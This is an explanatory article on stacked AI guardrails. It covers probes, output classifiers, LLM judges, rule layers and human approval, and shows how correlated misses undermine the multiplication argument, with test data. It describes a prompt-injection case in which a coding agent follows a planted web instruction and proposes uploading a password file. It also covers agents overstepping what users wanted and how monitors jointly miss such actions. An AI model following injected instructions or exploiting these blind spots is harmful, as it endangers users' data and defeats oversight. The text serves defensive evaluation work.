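# Correlated misses and accumulating false alarms in stacked AI guardrails

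## What is a guardrail stack, and how can it be wrong?

A guardrail is a component that checks an AI system's input, output, internal state or proposed action and can block it, flag it or make the model refuse. Developers usually deploy several around the same system, and together these form a guardrail stack, with each guardrail as one layer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, describes guardrails as "a layered defense mechanism" and warns that a single one is unlikely to provide enough protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, notes that developers increasingly combine models trained for safety with input and output filters and other monitors.

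A guardrail stack can err by letting something harmful through or by blocking something harmless, and each extra layer affects both errors. The usual case for stacking assumes that the layers make mistakes on different items. When they miss the same harmful items, the stack lets more through than its builders calculated, while the harmless requests that each layer blocks by mistake keep adding up.

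### One request through the stack

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software) to find out why last night's build failed and fix it. The agent reads log files and looks up an error message on the web. One page contains a planted instruction to post the project's password file to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction and proposes the upload.

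The input filter checks the programmer's message before it reaches the model. The filter may be a blocklist, a length limit, a pattern match or a small classifier trained to recognise unsafe requests. Here the message is harmless, and the filter correctly passes it. The danger comes later, from a web page that this filter never receives. Some stacks therefore screen fetched material too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent and attaches a warning to anything that resembles a hijacking attempt.

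A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state. As the model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe turns these numbers into a score for how harmful the text looks. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the text. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as a separate language model does, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The paper also reports that existing kinds of probe did badly on long inputs after training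 on short ones, which is a problem when monitoring an agent whose working text fills up with logs.

The model's own refusal is also a layer, since developers train models to decline harmful requests. In this example, the model has more context than the other layers because it reads the programmer's message, the logs and the planted instruction together. But it is also the component that the planted instruction targets. Kramár and colleagues judge that current training of this kind is not robust enough to suffice.

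An output classifier reads what the model writes. Some read only the reply, while an exchange classifier reads the reply alongside the prompt, which helps when a reply looks innocuous until one knows what the user asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on testers' attacks against both designs at Anthropic. The testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries to the older system, which had one classifier on the input and another on the output alone, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, though a count of two makes the ratio uncertain. In the programmer's case neither design may help much, because the harm is in the agent's command, and its message could be a bland note about fixing the build.

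So agents need a check on each proposed action. A rule layer matches hand-written patterns against the text of the action and uses no model output. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests one with 174 patterns. A rule layer will stop the upload only if somebody wrote a pattern that covers it. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it is safe. Its input can be deliberately limited. The judge in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent fetched, so that persuasive text in either can't sway the decision. The two kinds of check often run together. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies fixed deny rules first, and these still block whatever they match.

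The last layer is human approval, in which a person sees the proposed command and clicks yes or no. Developers have been relying on this layer less, partly because people who face many prompts tend to approve them without much scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A judge replaces the human approver and rules only on actions that would leave the sandbox, the walled-off part of the machine where the agent works freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the judge approved 713 of the rest and denied 7.

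Few products have all of these layers, and the order varies. The layers process different content, and some never receive the part of an attack that makes it harmful.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a harmful item that a layer lets through, and the layer's miss rate is the share of harmful items it misses. A false alarm is a harmless item that the layer blocks or flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks or flags. The two rates have different denominators. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a layer with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate misses 10 harmful requests and blocks or flags about 20,000 harmless ones.

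Many layers give each item a score, then block it if the score is above a threshold and let it pass if the score is below. The table shows results for an invented layer tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. In each cell, the first number is for a low threshold and the second is for a higher one.

| | Layer blocks | Layer lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 harmful items** | 950 → 900 | misses: 50 → 100 |
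| **1,000 harmless items** | false alarms: 60 → 20 | 940 → 980 |

Raising the threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 6% to 2% but doubles the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Every layer faces this trade-off unless its scores perfectly separate harmful from harmless content. In practice the scores overlap, and in some fields they overlap heavily. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble ordinary defensive security work.

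Developers often set the false alarm rate first and accept the miss rate that comes with it. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparison of output classifiers so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. A developer who is more worried about misses will accept more false alarms. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with deliberately conservative safeguards, which hand queries on some topics to a less capable model. The company acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they trigger in under 5% of sessions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then announced an update that cut biology-related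 handovers by about 85% in its testing.

The definition of a miss is unclear when a layer can return a third verdict, "review", which passes the item to a human. Whether a review counts as a catch depends on whether someone is there to look and what they do next. Yang scored every result twice, counting reviews as catches and then as misses. On 560 actions that the layers should have blocked, one LLM judge answered "review" 47 times, while the other three judges did so between 2 and 17 times and the rule layer 3 times. Five of the study's conclusions reversed when the scoring changed, and all five favoured the judge that deferred to humans when reviews counted as catches. A miss rate for a layer that can return "review" therefore means little unless its publisher says how it counted reviews.

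### The any-block rule

The simplest way to combine layers is the any-block rule, under which the stack stops an item if at least one layer blocks it. A harmful item then gets through only if every layer misses it, so adding a layer can lower the stack's miss rate but never raise it. The new layer may also block harmless items that the other layers allow, and it can't undo their false alarms, so the stack's false alarm rate can only rise or stay the same.

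Two classifiers in a row do not always follow this rule. The judge in Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks each action first, and a slower stage that reasons step by step rechecks whatever the filter flagged. An action stays blocked only if both stages agree, so adding the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% with the fast filter alone to 0.4% with both stages. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the 17% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and it is best treated as a single layer whose first stage takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues also use a cascade,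 in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. The whole system flags 0.05% of production traffic.

### The multiplication argument

A stack might have two layers under the any-block rule, each with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. These figures are invented but plausible. The Codex judge failed to deny 9.7% of the synthetic overstepping actions that Trębacz and colleagues gave it, and it denied 0.9% of the requests in a sample of real traffic.

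Of 1,000 harmful items, the first layer misses 100. The second layer misses one in ten harmful items overall. If it also misses one in ten of those 100, 10 items get past both layers, for a joint miss rate of 1%. A third layer that did the same would lower the rate to 0.1%. This is the multiplication argument for stacking. In Yang's version, which uses measured rates, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

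The argument depends on the phrase "as it does with harmful items generally". The second layer's 10% miss rate is an average over every harmful item in the test, but the argument applies it to the 100 items that another guardrail has already missed. This is justified only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's miss does not change the chance that another misses the same item.

Layers fail together when a miss by the first layer makes a miss by the second more likely. Suppose the 100 items that got past the first layer are unusually hard to recognise, and the second layer misses 60 of them. Then 60 items in 1,000 get through, six times the 10 expected from multiplying the miss rates. In the worst case, both layers miss the same 100 items and the second adds no protection. In the best case, they never miss the same item and nothing gets through. Safety engineers often draw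 the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard passes only if the holes line up.

Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish these cases. The second layer misses 100 of the 1,000 items in every case, so its published miss rate is 10% whether the stack lets through 0, 10, 60 or 100 of them.

The false alarm rate can vary much less than the joint miss rate. Each layer blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless items, so the stack blocks at least 20, if both layers block the same items, and at most 40, if they block entirely different ones. If the layers' false alarms are independent, the stack blocks just under 40 on average. Adding the second layer therefore gives a false alarm rate between 2% and 4%, while the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 10%.

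People who recommend stacking sometimes state the assumption. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) advises stacking guardrails because their mistakes "are likely to be uncorrelated". Anthropic argues more specifically that, in Claude Code, an injected instruction has to get past the check on fetched material and then produce a command that the judge accepts, and the judge never reads the injected text. This is a decent reason to expect the two layers to fail on different attacks, but it is an argument from the design. Anthropic's post reports miss rates for the judge but no joint miss rate for the pair.

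A worked example in the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) shows how far the argument depends on what each layer can read. The example uses made-up rates. A model that refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50% together let 6% through. Against instructions hidden in a retrieved document, the input filter lowers the share that gets through only from 80% to 76%. The input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The book then lists ways independence can fail, including a request in a language or script that neither filter can parse.

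Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that research on combining classifiers long ago established the principle that combination helps to the extent that the members fail on different inputs. One has to check that they do, because two mechanisms that look different may still fail on the same inputs. They add that overlap does not make a second layer worthless. In the example with 60 shared misses, the second layer still catches 40 harmful items that the first let through, although multiplying the miss rates predicted 90.

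## How does correlation change the combined miss rate?

A stack's joint miss rate is the share of harmful items that every layer lets through. It depends on each layer's own miss rate and on how much the misses overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the miss correlation, φ, which is 0 when the layers miss items independently, positive when they tend to miss the same items, and negative when they tend to miss different ones.

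### The formula for two layers

Take a set of harmful items and give each layer a score of 1 for every item it misses and 0 for every item it catches. A layer's average score is its miss rate, p₁ or p₂. Now multiply the two layers' scores item by item. The product is 1 only where both layers missed, so the average product is the joint miss rate. Independent layers would have a joint miss rate of p₁p₂, and any gap between that and the actual figure comes from overlap. Dividing the gap by the two standard deviations, which for scores of 0 and 1 are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives φ. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

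joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √( p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂) )

The multiplication argument for stacking leaves out the second term. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this argument is the special case where φ is 0.

When two layers each miss 10%, the square root is 9%, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus φ times 9%. That gives 1% if φ is 0, 4.6% if φ is 0.4 and 10% if φ is 1. In the earlier example, where the layers shared 60 misses in 1,000 items, φ was about 0.56. A value of 0.4 is realistic for some pairs, since Yang found a median of 0.43 between LLM judges when reviews counted as misses.

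Dividing the joint miss rate by p₁ gives the chance that the second layer misses an item that the first missed. At a φ of 0.4, this chance is 46%, rather than the 10% used in the multiplication argument. When the two miss rates are equal, the result is the same as if the second layer copied the first layer's verdict on a random 40% of items and judged the other 60% independently.

The same φ raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor, compared with multiplying the layers' miss rates, when those rates are low. The table gives the joint miss rate for two layers with equal miss rates.

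| Each layer's miss rate | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% | 1% |

If a developer cuts both miss rates from 10% to 1%, independent layers would let through a hundredth as much as before. With φ fixed at 0.4, they let through about an eleventh. Even a φ of 0.1, which most people would call weak, makes the joint miss rate of two 1% layers eleven times what multiplication predicts. (In practice φ would probably change as the layers improved, and it could move either way.)

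The formula is an exact identity, so it can't predict the combined miss rate by itself. To measure φ, a tester has to run both layers on the same harmful items, and can then count the joint misses directly. φ is mainly useful for comparing pairs of layers, or for calculating how much the combined miss rate would rise if the misses overlapped more. A measured φ describes one set of items, and a different mix of attacks may give a different value.

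Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the identity assumes both layers judge the same input in parallel. Deployed layers often run in sequence, and some alter the text. A layer that adds a safety instruction to the prompt, or scrambles a few characters to disrupt an attack, changes the next layer's input. A φ measured with the layers in parallel may then be wrong for the deployed system.

### The ceiling on φ

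The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two layers' miss rates, because every item that both layers miss is one that the better layer misses. It can fall to zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if each layer misses 70% of items, both must miss at least 40% of all items.

These bounds also limit φ. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, give the limits for any two yes-or-no variables. Their own interest is in finance, where the variables might be company defaults or the success of drug trials, but the algebra is the same for misses. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the ceiling is:

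highest possible φ = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

If two layers have equal miss rates, the correlation between their misses can be as high as 1. If they miss 5% and 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46, because at that value the weaker layer already misses everything the better layer misses.

The same φ of 0.4 can mean different things. For two layers with 10% miss rates, it puts the joint miss rate 40% of the way from independence to complete overlap. For the pair with 5% and 20% miss rates, it puts the joint rate 87% of the way there, at 4.5% out of a possible 5%. Yang therefore reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its maximum.

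In one of Yang's pairs, one LLM judge missed only 8 of 560 harmful actions when reviews counted as catches. The other judge missed 6 of those 8, yet the φ between them was a modest 0.25, because the highest φ possible for that pair was only about 0.35.

### When a correlated layer still helps

Adding a second layer lowers the miss rate by p₁, the first layer's miss rate, times the chance that the second layer catches what the first missed. For two layers with 10% miss rates and a correlation φ of 0.4 between their misses, the drop is 10% × 54%, or 5.4 percentage points, compared with 9 points if the layers were independent.

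The benefit of a second layer disappears only if it misses everything the first one misses. If both layers have the same miss rate, this requires a φ of 1, but a weaker second layer can reach that point at a much lower φ. At a φ of 0.4, for example, adding a layer that misses 20% to one that misses 5% lowers the miss rate only from 5% to 4.5%, and it also adds the new layer's false alarms.

Adding a more accurate layer can leave a higher joint miss rate than adding a less accurate one, if its misses are more correlated with the first layer's. For example, if the first layer misses 10% of harmful items, adding a layer that misses 15% and has a φ of 0.05 with the first brings the joint miss rate down to 2.0%. Adding a layer that misses only 5% but has a φ of 0.5 brings it down to only 3.8%.

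*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) proves the general condition for a system that answers questions about images. For guardrails, the condition means that swapping in a more accurate second layer makes the pair worse if the second term of the formula rises by more than p₁p₂ falls. In the example, p₁p₂ falls by 1 point and the second term rises by about 2.7 points. Ding and Zhang's system pairs a small model that zooms in on part of the image with a large model that answers from the whole image, even though a closer view might improve the large model's accuracy. If both models read the same misleading crop, both could get the answer wrong.

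### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers. The measure, multiplication-equivalent layers, is the number of independent layers that would let through as much as the real stack does:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of p₁p₂. Two 10% layers with a φ of 0.4 have a joint miss rate of 4.6%, and ln(0.046) divided by ln(0.1) is 1.34, so they give about as much protection as one and a third independent layers. Two independent layers would score 2, and a score above 2 means that the layers tend to miss different items. Yang took the idea from ecology, where a community's diversity is described as the number of equally common species that would produce it.

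With complete overlap, the score is at its floor, which is ln(smallest miss rate) divided by ln(g). The floor is 1 only when the miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart. The next table compares the two pairs used above, which both have a g of 10%.

| | 10% and 10% | 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Joint miss rate | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.34 | 1.35 |
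| Floor under complete overlap | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Position between floor (0) and independence (1) | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The first three rows are almost the same for both pairs, but the second layer cuts the miss rate by more than half in the first pair and by about a tenth in the second. Only the floor shows this difference, so Yang prints the floor beside every score.

The measure is uninformative when one layer is very weak. Yang tested a 50-pattern blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions. Its pairs with the LLM judges scored between 1.91 and 1.97, close to independence, but their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88. The gap between the floors and 2 was too small to distinguish overlap from independence.

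A high score does not mean that a stack is safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful items score a perfect 2 but let through 25% of them. The score also has no exact value when a test finds no joint misses, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This happened on one of Yang's test sets, where none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and any of the judges. The data supported only a lower limit on the score, which ranged from 1.39 to 1.56 depending on the judge.

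Other "effective numbers" measure different things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine language models that decided by majority vote how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges came to about 2.2 effective votes. Yang's formula gives about 2.6 for the same panel, because all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

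The two figures differ because one describes a majority vote and the other describes cases where every judge is wrong. Under a majority vote, weaker judges can outvote the best one, and Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on two of the three sets of sentence pairs. Under the any-block rule, an extra layer can't raise the miss rate. The number of effective votes should therefore not be used as a measure of joint misses.

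### The beta factor

Reliability engineers dealt with this problem long before AI guardrails existed. A plant may install two pumps in case one fails, but a flood or a maintenance mistake may disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to model it uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. The model treats the rest as independent.

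If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is then roughly:

βp + ((1−β)p)²

For two layers that each miss 10%, a β of 0.43 again gives a combined miss rate of 4.6%. β and φ are close when the layers' miss rates are equal and small. β rises as the layers' misses overlap more, while Yang's score falls. Yang also notes that a developer can't use β to work out how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

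The beta factor fits guardrails less well than pumps. It suits redundant components with similar failure rates, but a rule layer and an LLM judge may have very different ones. It also treats every excess joint failure as the result of a shared cause that affects all the components, whereas guardrails can miss the same items because some harmful items are harder to recognise.

The assumption that a shared cause makes every layer miss matters more as the stack grows. With a β of 0.43, a third layer with a 10% miss rate would lower the joint miss rate only from 4.6% to 4.3%, and adding more layers could never get it below βp, which is also about 4.3%. Analysts of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, with separate parameters for failures that disable two components, three components and so on.

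### Three or more layers

For a stack of three layers, the developer can't calculate the combined miss rate from each layer's miss rate and the φ for each pair. Three layers can produce eight patterns of catches and misses on an item. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven unknowns, but the three miss rates and three pairwise correlations give only six facts. The missing fact is the share of items that all three layers miss, which is the combined miss rate itself. With five layers, there are 31 unknowns and 15 facts.

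The gap can be large. Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful items, and every pair has a φ of 0.4, so each pair shares 46 misses. Both columns below match these figures exactly.

| How many layers miss the item | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 46 |
| Exactly two | 138 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 24 | 162 |
| None | 838 | 792 |

The third layer catches everything that the first two let through in stack A, but none of it in stack B. No pairwise statistic can distinguish the two stacks, because every pair of layers behaves the same in both. Wong and Ben Chaouch give a general construction for cases like stack A, in which two failures can coincide but three never do.

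Real stacks probably fall between these extremes. If the layers' misses overlap only because some harmful items are harder to catch than others, a common statistical model, the beta-binomial (unrelated to the beta factor), gives a joint miss rate of about 2.8% for the three layers. That figure depends on the model, and the pairwise data alone aren't enough to tell whether the model is right.

Simulation doesn't solve this problem and can introduce new errors. A common method draws correlated random numbers from a bell curve and records a miss whenever a layer's number falls below a threshold. Wong and Ben Chaouch show that the correlation between the misses differs from the correlation between the numbers. In their simulations, correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 between the numbers produced correlations of only 0.57 and 0.21 between the misses. A developer who uses a measured φ as the correlation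 between the numbers will therefore simulate too little overlap and underestimate the joint miss rate.

Wong and Ben Chaouch offer a program that searches directly for a set of probabilities, one for each combination of events, that matches the required rates and correlations, or proves that none exists. It returns one solution even when many would fit. In their worked example, three events have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 60%, and the program's solution has all three happening together 16.9% of the time, but any figure from 14.3% to 19.6% would fit the same rates and correlations. If the events were guardrail misses, the calculated joint miss rate would depend on which solution the program returned.

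## How often do guardrails miss the same harmful actions in tests?

The most direct evidence for agents comes from Yang, who ran five guardrails on the same 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands, file operations and network requests. A guardrail should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and attach a warning to 180. One guardrail was a rule layer with 174 patterns. The other four were LLM judges, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the others using Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

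Nobody rewrote the actions to get them past these particular layers, so the results apply to known kinds of dangerous actions. They don't measure how well the layers would stop a determined attacker, which Alotaibi and Ahmed studied for chatbot defences.

Each judge saw the type of action, the tool, the content and the parameters. The test cases also had written descriptions, which Yang hid from the judges because 126 of the 560 for harmful cases contained a word that revealed the threat. The rule layer read the descriptions, but hiding them changed only 2 of its 560 verdicts.

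The rule layer is part of a guardrail system that Yang also built and describes in *AgentTrust* (2026). It has four possible verdicts: "allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a human or a second check. The judges used the same four verdicts. Under the stricter of Yang's two definitions of a miss, "review" counts as one.

### Pairs of judges and pairs with a rule layer

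The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%, when reviews counted as catches. They both missed 29 of the actions, or 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 6, or 1.1%. Each judge caught only about half of the 59 actions the other missed.

The rule layer did slightly worse than either judge, with 75 misses (13.4%). But it missed only 7 of the 59 actions that the Opus judge missed, so both missed 1.3% of the actions, compared with a predicted 1.4%.

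The other pairs show the same contrast. The table uses the stricter definition of a miss. The expected figures come from multiplying the two layers' miss rates, and the floor is the score if their misses overlapped completely.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
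| Rules + Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules + Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Haiku + Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |

The miss correlation φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and all six values were statistically significant. For the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge, it was between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. Two judges together were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rule layer with one judge was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

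Adding more judges helped only a little. All four together missed 19 actions under the stricter definition, more than the rule layer and any single judge missed together. This comparison depends on whether reviews count as catches, because the GPT-5.5 judge sent so many actions to a human. If they do, the four judges missed only 5.

The gap between the two kinds of pair is unlikely to be due to chance. When Yang resampled the 560 actions to estimate the uncertainty under the stricter definition, the ranges for the two groups did not overlap, although they overlapped slightly under a more conservative method. The pairs with the rule layer also scored higher on each of the three test sets that the actions came from, but each set is too small to be conclusive on its own.

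Yang tested the three Claude judges again with fixed model versions, and some individual miss rates changed a great deal. The Sonnet judge had missed 95 actions in the main run, but an older version missed only 21, counting reviews as catches. The contrast between the pairs barely changed, however. Under the stricter definition, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

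### Judges from different vendors

A developer might try to reduce the overlap by using judges from different companies. In the table, pairs that include GPT-5.5 score slightly higher than pairs of Claude models. Yang doesn't attribute this difference to the mix of companies, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run with larger batches and incomplete records.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang ran a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three test sets, which contain 431 of the harmful actions. Under the stricter definition, DeepSeek's pairings with the other four judges scored from 1.26 (with GPT-5.5) to 1.34, about the same as a pair of Claude models. DeepSeek paired with the rule layer scored 1.83.

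In these tests, judges from different vendors were no more independent than judges from the same vendor. The tests covered only three vendors, and every judge was a general-purpose chat model using the same prompt template, but other measurements of judge panels (below) show the same result.

### What an extra layer adds

Yang then asked how many harmful actions a new layer would catch among those that a developer's three existing judges let through.

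Choosing three of the four judges gives four possible stacks. Under the stricter definition, these stacks missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 harmful actions, for a total of 98, counting an action once for each stack that missed it. The next table shows how many of these each addition caught.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Caught, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
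| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge have almost the same miss rate when tested alone, but the rule layer caught about four times as many of the harmful actions that the rest of the stack missed. In one of the four stacks, the fourth judge caught nothing new. The rule layer's lead shrinks to 31 against 21 when sending an action for review counts as a catch.

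The extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth on test cases that its author had not consulted when writing it, but it caught nothing that any of the three-judge stacks had let through. This result is the most awkward for anyone who chooses guardrails by their published accuracy. Most of the pack's gains came on a set of cloud-related actions, where it newly caught 15 under the stricter definition, but each of the four judges had already caught all 15.

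The pack also made the rule layer look less independent. It removed only misses that the judges had caught, so a larger share of the rule layer's remaining misses were ones the judges also missed. On the cloud-related set, the rule layer's scores with the four judges fell from 1.75–2.05 layers to 1.56–1.88, while the number of joint misses stayed the same. The score can therefore fall even when the layer improves and the stack is no worse.

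The blocklist misses so many harmful actions that it would be ruled out in most comparisons, but it added 9 catches, while the cloud rules added none.

These are only four examples, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. The pack newly caught fewer than twenty harmful actions, and a different pack might have caught some that the judges miss. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a layer's own miss rate does not determine how much it will add to a stack.

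### Limits of the rule layer's result

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions. Yang tuned the rules on one test set of 300 actions. When an action in another set of 630 exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action in the set. In the AgentTrust paper, Yang notes that the scores on this second set were measured after the rules had been patched, so they don't show how the rules would do on unseen cases. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each set.

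The third set has 189 actions involving cloud accounts, build systems, databases and similar services, which the default rules were not written to cover. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions, or 53%. Even if its misses were independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions the other layer missed.

This changed which stacks did best. On the 630-action set, a rule layer with a judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons under the stricter definition, but it did so in only 1 of 12 on the unfamiliar set. The third set may also be easier than real traffic, because it kept only actions on which a human annotator agreed with the original label.

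Yang also tried to show that the rule layer and the judges are independent, which requires more evidence than failing to find a correlation. The test used the odds ratio, which is 1 when a miss by one layer doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other. Yang decided in advance to count a pair as independent if the range of odds ratios compatible with the data fell between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after Yang corrected for testing several pairs. For three of the four pairs, 560 actions were too few for the pair to pass even with an odds ratio of exactly 1. For the rule layer with GPT-5.5, when reviews counted as catches, the range was 0.31 to 10.

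A looser test required only that φ be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 with Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly linked. Yang had included the pairs of judges as a control to catch this problem, and discarded the test. Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but a modest one could still exist.

Yang built the rule layer, and all three test sets came from the same project, so the most valuable check uses somebody else's data. Yang ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 command-line snippets from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky code. Under the stricter definition, the rule layer missed 431 snippets (77%) and the judges each missed between 336 and 407 (60% to 73%).

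The difference between the two kinds of pair also shrank. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs that included the rule layer scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions but only 0.43 to 0.49 on RedCode-Exec, about halfway to independence. They were still more independent than the pairs of judges, which scored 0.11 to 0.19. For a developer, the RedCode-Exec scores are probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the near-perfect scores on the original actions.

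### Joint errors in intrusion triage

Researchers in other fields have measured the same kind of overlap on far more data. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, studied software that sorts network traffic into four severity levels so that security analysts know which alerts to read first. They used two different kinds of classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees and a nearest-neighbour classifier that looks up the five most similar records in its training data.

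On 82,332 records that neither classifier had trained on, the random forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many, and the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. Under Yang's formula, this pair would count as about 1.23 independent layers, close to the bottom of the range for two LLM judges.

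Errors here include rating harmless traffic as too severe, which isn't a miss. McDonnell and colleagues therefore looked separately at dangerous errors, where the system rated a record as less severe than it was. When the two classifiers disagree, their system adopts the more severe rating. 1,793 dangerous errors remained after this rule was applied, and the classifiers had agreed on 1,625 of them (90.6%). That share is so high partly because the rule had already removed most of the dangerous errors that involved disagreement. Still, an analyst who looked only at disagreements would never see those 1,625 records.

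The overlap was weaker in a second test, which involved predicting readmission from 20,354 hospital records of patients with diabetes. There, φ was 0.28, and joint errors were 1.3 times the number expected under independence. The ratio exaggerates the difference between the two tests because the random forest was wrong about half the time on the hospital data, which limited the ratio to about 2 even with complete overlap.

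McDonnell and colleagues also replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a third type, a support vector machine, which separates classes by fitting a boundary between them. On network traffic, this lowered φ from 0.61 to 0.52 and reduced dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points. On the hospital data, it raised φ from 0.28 to 0.70 and increased dangerous errors by 3.1 percentage points. Two layers that use different methods are therefore worth testing together, but they may still fail on the same items.

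### Joint errors in panels of LLM judges

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work often have several of them vote. Like guardrails in a stack, the models on such a panel can be wrong about the same items.

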